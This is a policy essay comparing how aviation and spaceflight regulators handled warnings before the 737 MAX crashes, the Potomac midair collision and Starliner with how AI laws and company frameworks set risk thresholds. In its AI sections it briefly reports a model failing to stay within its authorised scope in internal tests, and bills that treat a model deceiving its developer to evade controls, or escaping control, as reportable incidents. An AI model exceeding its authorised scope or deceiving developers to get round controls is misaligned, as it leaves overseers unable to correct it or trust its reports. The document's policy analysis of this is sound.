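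The committee's staff read the estimate of 15 crashes in 30 years as one crash every two years. But most of the aircraft in the calculation had not been built yet, and the FAA was planning for a fix by July 2019. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes is about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would accumulate about 230 aircraft-years. On the FAA's assumptions, then, the chance of another crash before the fix was roughly 1 in 40. An official might have thought this risk reasonable for a few months, but if each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the crash rate per flight hour was about 35 times the limit for catastrophic failures.

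The estimate depended almost entirely on how often pilots would recover from an MCAS misfire. By December 2018, MCAS was known to have misfired on two flights of the same Lion Air aircraft. The first crew recovered and the second crashed. Two flights are too few to establish a rate, but a crash in one of them would be unlikely if only 1 crew in 100 failed to recover, as the estimate assumed. If half of all crews failed, the expected number of crashes before July would rise from 0.025 to slightly more than one.

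In February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, briefed the committee's leaders, and the FAA described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Bahrami later told committee staff that he did not know the details of the December analysis, and the FAA refused to say which of its leaders had seen it. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, testified that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash, but later acknowledged in writing that it had known a faulty sensor triggered MCAS.

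The committee blamed Boeing's assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. One party's staff wrote the report, but much of their evidence came from Boeing's and the FAA's own documents. Both had reviewed the certification after the first crash and found no breach of the regulations. The staff took this as proof that the regulations were at fault, since a model judged compliant had crashed twice in five months.

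The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once per event, and pilots now train in a simulator for its failure. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA and told the agency to review its assumptions about how pilots react.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. No authority had stated how likely such a collision was. The FAA had drawn a helicopter route along the river with a ceiling of 200 feet near the airport. A helicopter on the route could pass as little as 75 feet below a jet descending to one of the runways, yet some helicopter operators believed that staying below the ceiling would keep them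 clear of airliners.

In March 2025 the NTSB reported that Reagan National Airport, near Washington, had handled about 944,000 commercial flights between October 2021 and December 2024. In that period, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of these encounters, about 26 a year, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. If 1 in 100 of those closest encounters ended in a collision, the airport could expect one about every four years.

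These records existed before the accident, but NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that the FAA neither analysed them adequately nor acted in time. The agency also did not act on suggestions from local controllers and helicopter operators who had pointed out where conflicts occurred. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters near major airports, so its safety staff did not know that crews routinely flew above the altitude ceiling.

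Controllers kept traffic moving by letting helicopter pilots watch for airliners themselves. On the night of the collision, one controller handled both helicopters and airliners, although enough staff were on duty to split the work. He and the pilots on his frequency made 29 transmissions in the last two minutes. The helicopter's instructor twice said he could see the airliner, and the controller approved his request to keep clear of it by sight. The helicopter was at 278 feet when it hit the airliner. In *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her Senate testimony as the board's chairwoman, Homendy (2026) explains that controllers find it harder to notice when relying on pilots' sight is failing because it has worked so many times before.

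The first cause the board named was the FAA's placement of the route so close to a runway approach, according to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026). The board also made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. One concerned equipment called ADS-B In, which shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. Aircraft in busy airspace must already broadcast their own position, but they don't have to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's signals. ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The NTSB had recommended this technology since 2008.

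The FAA closed the stretch of the route near the airport to most helicopters within weeks of the accident. New equipment rules have taken much longer:

- In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed a bill, the ROTOR Act, that would require ADS-B In.
- The Pentagon first endorsed the bill and then withdrew its support, citing costs and security, CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reports. In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure.
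- In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 to 10. Homendy had called an early version "watered down", according to WTOP News' *House approves aviation safety bill based on deadly midair collision near Washington* (2026), but the board said that the amended text would address its recommendations. The victims' families still objected that military helicopters might be able to keep flying training missions without broadcasting their position.
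- In October the Army released its own investigation, which recommended receivers for helicopters over dense cities. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) reports that the Army had finished it in May.
- On 17 November, senators announced a deal on civilian aircraft. The rules for military aircraft remained unsettled, according to Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*.

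If Congress does not pass a bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the next Congress will have to start again. Still, the progress so far is good by the NTSB's usual standard. When two House committees approved the ALERT Act, Homendy said that congressional committees had never before approved a bill covering all of the board's recommendations after a major aviation disaster, according to Reuters' *House Panels Advance Sweeping Aviation Safety Bill* (2026).

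The military exemption exists because anyone with a cheap receiver can follow an aircraft that broadcasts its position, but the Black Hawk was on a training flight. Its crew had permission not to broadcast, and the Army's investigator found that an equipment fault also contributed. The Army has since had to check the settings on all 3,585 of its helicopters.

### Starliner

In the fifth case, in which nobody died, Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024 on a test flight planned to last 8 to 14 days. NASA required the chance of losing a crew on a full-length mission to be no higher than 1 in 270, and before the launch its managers estimated Starliner's at about 1 in 295.

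Two earlier uncrewed flights had given reasons for doubt. In 2019 a software error kept the capsule from reaching the station, and in 2022 several thrusters shut down. Shortly before the 2024 launch, engineers also found a helium leak in the propulsion system, which NASA decided was small enough to fly with. As the capsule approached the station, several thrusters failed and it temporarily lost some of its ability to manoeuvre, but the crew managed to dock.

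After months of debate, NASA sent Starliner home empty, and it landed safely. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule nine months after their launch.

On 19 February 2026 NASA released a 311-page investigation report on the Starliner flight and classified it as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category, which also includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia. NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said that Starliner had design faults but that the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership", according to Scientific American. He also said that NASA should have declared a serious mishap from the start, and blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing in the programme and flights on schedule (ClickOrlando, 2026).

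The delay mattered because a Type A mishap normally requires an independent investigation. Until NASA started one in 2025, the people running the programme were largely judging their own decisions. Isaacman announced leadership changes and said no more astronauts would fly on Starliner until engineers understood and fixed its problems. NASA had already decided in November 2025 that the next flight would carry only cargo.

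Isaacman took office after the flight, so he was criticising his predecessors' decisions and risked less by being frank. His classification still goes against the usual tendency to treat a near miss as a success. That would have been easy here, because both astronauts survived and the capsule they had left behind landed without trouble.

### What recurs and what does not

In all five cases, somebody had relevant evidence before the accident or the dangerous flight. The people who could have stopped the flights often didn't have it or didn't understand it. Thiokol's engineers argued with booster managers, whose superiors never heard about the argument. The NTSB found the 15,214 close encounters in data that the FAA could have analysed at any time.

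Better risk estimates would have helped officials in only some of these cases. The shuttle managers' figure in 1986 was wrong by a factor of about 1,500. Before Columbia, NASA's estimate for the whole shuttle was within a factor of about two of its eventual record, but managers still misjudged the danger from the foam. In the Washington case, nobody had an estimate. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA calculated an alarming risk estimate but let the aircraft keep flying.

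The 737 MAX is also an exception to the normalization of deviance. O-ring erosion, falling foam and close encounters with helicopters became familiar because they kept ending harmlessly, whereas the FAA decided to keep the 737 MAX flying after a crash that had killed 189 people. Officials had plenty of reason to be alarmed, but they believed that a reminder to pilots would be enough until Boeing changed the software.

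Outright rule-breaking played a smaller part than one might expect. NASA waived its launch constraint through official procedures, and Boeing and the FAA both judged the 737 MAX compliant. The pressure to continue differed by case. NASA had launch schedules to meet and wanted to keep a contractor, Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots, and controllers in Washington were running a crowded airport.

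Cases picked in hindsight cannot show how often organisations heed warnings, but NASA's managers did heed one with Starliner. They chose not to risk bringing the crew home in the capsule, although its safe landing later suggested that the crew might well have returned safely in it.

### The reply from aviation's long-run record

Defenders of the present system can point out that flying became much safer over the same period. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide average risk of a passenger dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, even though the later period includes the Ethiopian Airlines and Java Sea crashes. Defenders can argue that a system that regularly ignored its own evidence could hardly have achieved this 39-fold improvement.

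This is a strong argument against treating the 737 MAX or the Washington collision as typical of aviation. It applies as poorly to spaceflight as to reactors, because the shuttle made only as many flights in 30 years as American airlines complete in about ten minutes, and the shuttle kept changing during those years.

Even in aviation, regulators seem to learn faster from crashes than from near misses. The FAA had more than three years of recorded close encounters, but it moved helicopters away from the runway approach only in the weeks after the collision. A good industry-wide average can also hide a dangerous exception, as it did with the 737 MAX. The aircraft had two fatal crashes in well under a million flights before regulators grounded it, roughly ten times the usual rate for modern jets.

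## Risk thresholds for advanced AI in law and company policy

NASA had stated a numerical risk for the shuttle, so investigators could compare it with the shuttle's record. Companies that build the most capable AI models rarely give such a number. Most have instead adopted capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards for any model that has a specified ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold would set the highest acceptable probability of a given harm.

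The same ability can carry very different risks. A model that writes attack software is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if only twenty vetted engineers can use it, and even more dangerous if hospitals are slow to update their computers. Lawmakers also use compute thresholds, which are based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's law starts at 10^26. Authorities can use these thresholds to decide which models to examine, but not to judge whether a model's risk is acceptable.

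### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that companies need both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A risk threshold is better in principle because it concerns the harm itself, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. Testers can measure capabilities with much less uncertainty. The paper therefore recommends that a company first define a risk threshold, use it to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

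An imaginary company might do this as follows:

1. It decides that its model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people.
2. Its analysts estimate that ten groups a year attempt such an attack and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model. The existing risk is therefore about 1 in 10,000 a year.
3. The model may at most double each group's chance. If tests suggest that it would do more than that, the company needs safeguards.
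4. If the safeguards keep nine groups out of ten from getting any help, the model may raise the tenth group's chance up to elevenfold.

The result depends heavily on the second step. If a hundred groups make the attempt, the existing risk is 1 in 1,000, and the model may raise each group's chance by only a tenth. The company can test its own model, but intelligence agencies know more about the groups. Koessler and colleagues cite this split in knowledge as one reason AI risks are so hard to estimate, along with the lack of past incidents and poor understanding of why models fail.

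Koessler and colleagues still saw advantages in a stated risk level. It lets a company compare cyberattacks with biological weapons in the same units, and setting the limit before seeing the estimate keeps the company from deciding afterwards that the estimated risk is acceptable. But the company can still lower the estimate to meet the limit, much as the shuttle's managers arrived at their estimate of 1 in 100,000. Koessler and colleagues suggested giving each step of an attack to a different assessor, so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate. Given these weaknesses, they wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

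Since then, companies have mostly adopted the second half of this advice without the first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that capability thresholds were still the usual test of acceptable risk. These thresholds mainly show that a harm is possible, and often leave out how many people would attempt it and how well society could defend itself.

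### The Seoul commitments and the EU code

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They could define the thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, so a company could keep its promises without stating a probability. Governments at the summit said they intended to identify thresholds too.

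The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must explain how it decides whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. It normally does so by defining measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and it may add estimates of risk. It must also leave a safety margin for errors, such as testers failing to draw out everything the model can do.

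Ziosi and colleagues note that the code accepts risk estimates in several forms, including a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, or a label such as "moderate". They also found that companies often leave out the safety margin. The code requires a company to have an acceptance rule but lets the company propose the level, whereas in aviation the regulator sets it.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

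American lawmakers have been more specific about the size of the harm. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading the developer's control. The bill gave companies 15 days to report security incidents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

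New York's RAISE Act similarly requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Illinois went further as the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework, but that doesn't settle whether the framework permits too much risk.

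The proposed federal FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes that draft's rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification. The bill, introduced in July, uses the same figures as California. Licensed outside organisations would review the largest developers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines as those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. Under the official text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the reviewers would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The definition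 of catastrophic risk does not set an acceptable level, but according to the bill's summary, later rules would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and those rules could include a figure.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, privately offered US lawmakers its own draft bill in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

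| Source of the line | Harm to people | Damage | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, FRONTIER Act | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | over $1 billion | "foreseeable and material" |
| Anthropic's draft | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | over $1 billion | "foreseeable, imminent" |
| xAI's framework (2025) | more than 100 deaths | over $1 billion | none |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | none |
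| HSE, one major industrial site | 50 or more deaths | none | once in 5,000 years |

British regulators chose, by coincidence, almost the same number of deaths for major industrial sites as California did for AI, but they also set a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. The American thresholds describe likelihood only with adjectives such as "material". If twenty advanced models were in use and each had a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of causing such a disaster, one could be expected about every 250 years. If a court decided that a risk becomes "material" only at 1 in 100 a year, twenty models just below that level would cause a disaster about every five years on average, without any developer exceeding the threshold.

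The "imminent" requirement is even harder to meet. A judge might reasonably decide that a 1% yearly chance of killing 50 people is not imminent, even though it is fifty times the British limit for an industrial site. California's definition also requires the deaths to come from a single incident, so it would not cover a model that contributed to ten accidents with 40 deaths each, or 400 deaths in total.

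One reason to write the law this way is that legislators can define a billion dollars of damage, but a probability threshold would require a method of estimating probability that nobody has. Another is that California uses its definition mainly to decide which risks a company must plan for. A severity threshold is suitable for that, but less suitable for deciding when the government may stop a model.

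The bills differ on the power to suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's summary. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours. Anthropic told Reuters that the draft would give the government the ability to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

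RBC-Ukraine's *Смерть 50 человек или миллиард убытков* ("The death of 50 people or a billion in losses"), which relays Politico's report, mentions the criticisms that AI companies could pay their own evaluators, although the fee could not depend on the result, and that the threshold ignores present problems such as AI agents that break into websites on their own. The second criticism describes the threshold accurately. The law firm Baker Botts observed in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident disclosed by the leading companies had caused a billion dollars of damage or widespread deaths. If such harm is the only trigger, the government would have had no occasion to use its power so far.

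The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by separating reporting from intervention. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis of the bill, points out that three of the bill's four triggers for reporting a "critical safety incident" require no harm at all. These include losing control of a model and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The government would learn of such near misses, but it could still use its strongest powers only when there was the prospect of a large disaster.

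None of this was settled by December 2026. On 19 November Trahan outlined revisions that would let officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards and would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one, but she had not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the new majority's plans for AI as still unclear.

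### Nobody has set an acceptable failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) compares AI rules in the European Union, China and the United States. It concludes that none of them specifies in measurable terms what risk is acceptable or how a company could prove compliance. The paper contrasts this with aviation, which has a one-in-a-billion limit.

Under one proposal, an authority would set a maximum probability of failure for each use of AI and the range of conditions in which it applies. Engineers would then test the system without needing to see how it works internally. They would make many small random changes to an input and record the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. If those scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical adjustment, the engineers can calculate how often such changes would cause a mistake. They would repeat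 this for many inputs, average the results and calculate a margin of error.

This separates the political choice from the technical one, as British nuclear regulation does. Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an automatic braking system, for which engineers can describe the conditions and recognise a failure. The method came within 1% of the exact answer on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions.

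The method is much less helpful for the disasters that the American bills address. It covers random errors but excludes deliberate attacks, and someone who wants a weapon will search for the one wording that works. The bell-curve assumption also fails for some kinds of input. The formula behind the margin of error, Hoeffding's inequality, requires a great many samples when failures are rare. An engineer needs about 18,000 samples to be 95% confident that an average is within 1 percentage point of the true value, and about 184 million to be equally confident that it is within 1 in 10,000.

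A failure rate measured in one set of conditions may not hold in another. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to a prompt's format shifted leading language models' refusal rates for harmful requests by 5 to 20 percentage points. A legislature could set an acceptable failure rate for such a model, but no test can yet show that the model meets it outside the laboratory.

### How company frameworks score

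The law gives AI companies little guidance, so they have written their own rules. In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18% (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

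The companies scored poorly on stating how much risk they would accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and nearly all the others scored below 10%. No company combined a severity with a probability. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe". OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A model's contribution to 500 deaths could therefore count as a catastrophe under California's law but not as severe harm under OpenAI's framework.

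The scores measure what companies have published, and some companies may do more or less than that internally. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the safety report its framework had promised. SaferAI also chose a demanding standard that some of its own staff had helped to develop, and it had helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. These are reasons to distrust the exact ranking, but they matter less for the missing probabilities, because anyone can check the frameworks for them.

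Even the strongest companies fall short. SaferAI calculated that a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score only 39% on risk analysis, which includes stating an acceptable level of risk.

Some frameworks, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, had clauses that let the company consider how much risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Ziosi and colleagues warn that judging models by this "marginal risk" can let the total grow unnoticed, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each add 10% to the existing risk, the total grows to about 2.6 times its original level. Engineers make the same mistake when they judge each new patch of corrosion against the last one they accepted.

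### Anthropic's pause pledge

A risk threshold barely constrains a company until a model reaches it. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

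One reason Anthropic gave was that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Another was that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protection against theft by a determined state. Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

The last argument depends on what other developers do. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. Together they have a 3.9% chance. If one stops and nothing else changes, the figure falls to 3.0%. Stopping makes the world less safe only if rivals take over its work or grow more careless without it. Anthropic thinks its safety research and its influence on other companies reduce the risk from rivals. That is plausible, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing it, and outsiders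 can hardly check.

The new condition is also least likely to be met in a close race, when a pause is most needed. Nobody then has a significant lead, so a company with this rule would have no duty to pause, however dangerous its model. A nuclear operator cannot excuse itself by saying that rival plants are worse, because the regulator holds all of them to the same limit. Anthropic can fairly answer that no regulator sets a common limit for AI companies. CNA reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, which is consistent with refusing to stop alone. Refusing to stop alone is harder to reconcile with the promise that companies made in Seoul, which had no exception for a close race.

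### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It described in detail the security that a High model needs, but not what a Critical model needs.

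On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating, which none of its models had received before (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow.

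OpenAI argued that it could release the model because it was withholding the dangerous abilities. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This is consistent with the framework, under which the company must add safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold and may proceed once they are good enough.

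The threshold had some effect, since the company delayed work and restricted access. But the company gave no number for "good enough". SaferAI had found that no company set a measurable standard for such safeguards, such as allowing fewer than 1% of attempts to get round them to succeed. If 10,000 people a year try to misuse a model, 100 get through safeguards that stop 99% of them, and ten get through safeguards that stop 99.9%. Whether either figure is tolerable depends on how much harm those people could then do, and a rating of "Critical" suggests they could do a great deal.

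OpenAI also wrote the threshold, rated the model and judged the safeguards. The company can still decide against a release. Reuters reported that later in September it shelved the October launch of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In both cases the public had to rely on the company's judgement.

### A 10% chance in a decade

Even without an official figure for AI, one can ask how people's estimates of its risk compare with limits in other fields. Suppose someone believes that advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction within ten years. If the risk is the same each year, the yearly chance *p* satisfies

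(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.9,

which gives *p* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. Extinction kills everyone, so this is also each person's yearly chance of dying from it. British regulators normally refuse to let an industry impose more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death on a member of the public. The estimate is about 105 times that limit.

The person's estimate could be far off without changing the conclusion. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 0.1% over a decade, so any ten-year estimate above 1 in 1,000 exceeds what Britain would normally tolerate from a chemical plant. The comparison also ignores the size of the accident. The old Dutch formula, which divides 0.001 by the square of the number of deaths, would permit human extinction about once in 60 billion trillion years. No analysis could support such a figure, so the formula is useless at this scale, but it shows that a limit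 on individual risk is the more lenient choice.

Survey estimates are lower than 10% in a decade. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned thousands of AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other events, debated the same risks.

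| Estimate | Yearly equivalent | Compared with the British limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in 10 years (the example) | 1.05% | 105 times |
| 5% in 100 years (median AI researcher) | 0.05% | 5 times |
| 3% by 2100 (median AI specialist in the tournament) | 0.04% | 4 times |
| 0.38% by 2100 (median superforecaster) | 0.005% | half |

The researchers' figure includes permanent and severe loss of human power as well as extinction. The conversion assumes that the risk is spread evenly across years, though most people who worry about AI expect it to be concentrated in some of them. Both surveys are old for such a fast-moving field. Even so, the AI specialists' and superforecasters' estimates fall on opposite sides of the British limit, so whether AI exceeds it depends on which group's estimate is used.

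### Objections to the comparison

Critics object that these percentages are opinions, while a reactor's failure rate comes from data on pumps and valves. The survey results support this objection. Grace and colleagues asked one group about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI and another about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control AI. The second event is narrower, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. Estimates based on measurement would not double when the question became more specific. Experts may also have chosen to work on AI because they already thought it especially powerful.

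Defenders of the comparison can reply that risk estimates for reactors also contain opinion, since analysts have to judge how often a crew will misread its instruments or how large an earthquake to expect. But analysts can break the reactor problem into many parts and test some of them, which nobody has managed for human extinction. A better reply is that uncertainty does not make a risk small. Anyone who concludes that AI is within the British limit must be confident that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000, which is also an opinion. Koessler and colleagues make the related point that a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

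The calculation therefore shows what follows from a belief about the risk, not that AI breaches the limit. An executive who publicly puts the chance of extinction at 10% and continues to build the technology is, by their own estimate, accepting on everyone's behalf a risk far above what other industries are allowed to impose.

Another objection is that nuclear power and aviation are poor models for AI. A reactor has one purpose and one site, and it fails in ways that engineers can list. People use a general-purpose model for millions of different tasks, and some users try to make it cause harm. AI might also prevent many deaths, for example by speeding up medical research, and a limit that ignores benefits could stop it from doing so. HSE warned against applying its own limits to very different hazards.

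These differences make AI risks harder to calculate, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues answer the point about general purposes by letting regulators specify which harms count, such as single events that kill many people. Benefits can justify a higher limit, as in the maritime industry, which has set its limits by weighing lives against economic value. But benefits are not a reason to let the company that earns the revenue choose the limit.

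The comparison with aviation also makes aviation software look safer than it is. Levy and Perl write that no airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the industry's main standard. That may be true, but only because MCAS, the software that pushed two 737 MAX aircraft into the ground, did what its designers had specified. A rule about how often software departs from its specification does not protect against a wrong specification, and AI developers find it much harder than aircraft designers to specify what they want.

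Anyone who adapts a nuclear limit to AI must also decide whether it applies to each company or to all of them together. HSE applied its nuclear limit to each plant rather than the whole programme. If ten companies may each impose a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of extinction, the public faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. Separate limits are tolerable for reactors because a country can survive an accident at one and close the rest. For a harm that could happen only once, the limit would have to cover all the companies together, and someone would have to divide it among competitors in several countries.

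## What United States officials said about AI danger and what agencies did, 2025 to 2026

Most of the companies that would have to share a limit on AI risk are American, so the United States government has more power over them than any other government does. From January 2025 to December 2026, its leaders often played down the dangers of AI or treated losing to China as the bigger danger. Those two years therefore offer a test, though a poor one, of the suspicion that official reassurance reduces oversight.

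In the table, an act counts as more oversight if officials gained information about AI models or power over them, and as less oversight if officials or the public lost such information or power. A measure is binding if a company that ignores it breaks the law.

| Date | What officials said | What the government did | Change in oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | | Trump revokes President Biden's AI order | Less: a binding duty to report ends |
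| February 2025 | Vance criticises "hand-wringing about safety" | | |
| June 2025 | | Commerce Department renames the AI Safety Institute | Unchanged |
| December 2025 | Trump accuses Biden of trying to "paralyze this industry" | Trump orders challenges to state AI laws | Less, if the challenges succeed |
| April 2026 | | White House removes the testing centre's new director | Less |
| May and June 2026 | Trump says he won't endanger the lead over China | Trump signs the early-access order | More, voluntary |
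| June 2026 | | Officials stop the centre from publishing | Less for the public |
| Summer 2026 | | Export restriction blocks two Anthropic models | More, binding |
| 8–14 September 2026 | "It's going to be fine"; AI destroying humanity is a "HOAX" | | |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump calls the accord "morally binding" | Six companies sign the accord | More, voluntary |
| 29 September 2026 | | Trump renames AI "Super Intelligence" | Unchanged |
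| 30 September 2026 | | Federal Trade Commission confirms an investigation | More, binding |
| October 2026 | | Trump sets up the Super Intelligence Force | Unclear |
| October and November 2026 | | Centre's officials start reporting to the White House | Less independent |
| 3 December 2026 | White House sees no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography | Companies agree dates for the accord | More, voluntary |

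Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a single export restriction can matter more than several voluntary promises.

### What the president and vice president said

Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", although he added that not every safety concern should be dismissed. He also advised governments to ask who benefits when a large company requests safety rules, and he has worried that such requests are a "Trojan horse". Vance was questioning the companies' motives and the government's priorities, not claiming that AI is harmless.

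In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, President Trump told a reporter "It's going to be fine" and "We'll always have something to stop them," according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*. Two days after the warning, he said he had no concerns about the pace of AI, only about failing to win. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* reports that on 14 September he posted that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

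Within a week, Trump reassured people about AI in two different ways, by promising to stop dangerous AI and by calling the danger a hoax. The promise relies on a control, which he described only as "a little gear". The hoax claim gives officials no reason to build controls at all.

Other parts of the government sounded more worried. An industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most concerned, but that most of the administration wanted to accelerate. Trump had acknowledged "new national security considerations" from advanced AI in an order he signed in June. An agency head could have found support within the administration for either caution or acceleration.

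### The testing centre

The Commerce Department has a small unit that tests AI models before their release. Under Biden it was called the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The unit kept testing models after Lutnick removed "safety" from its name, so its names are weak evidence about its work.

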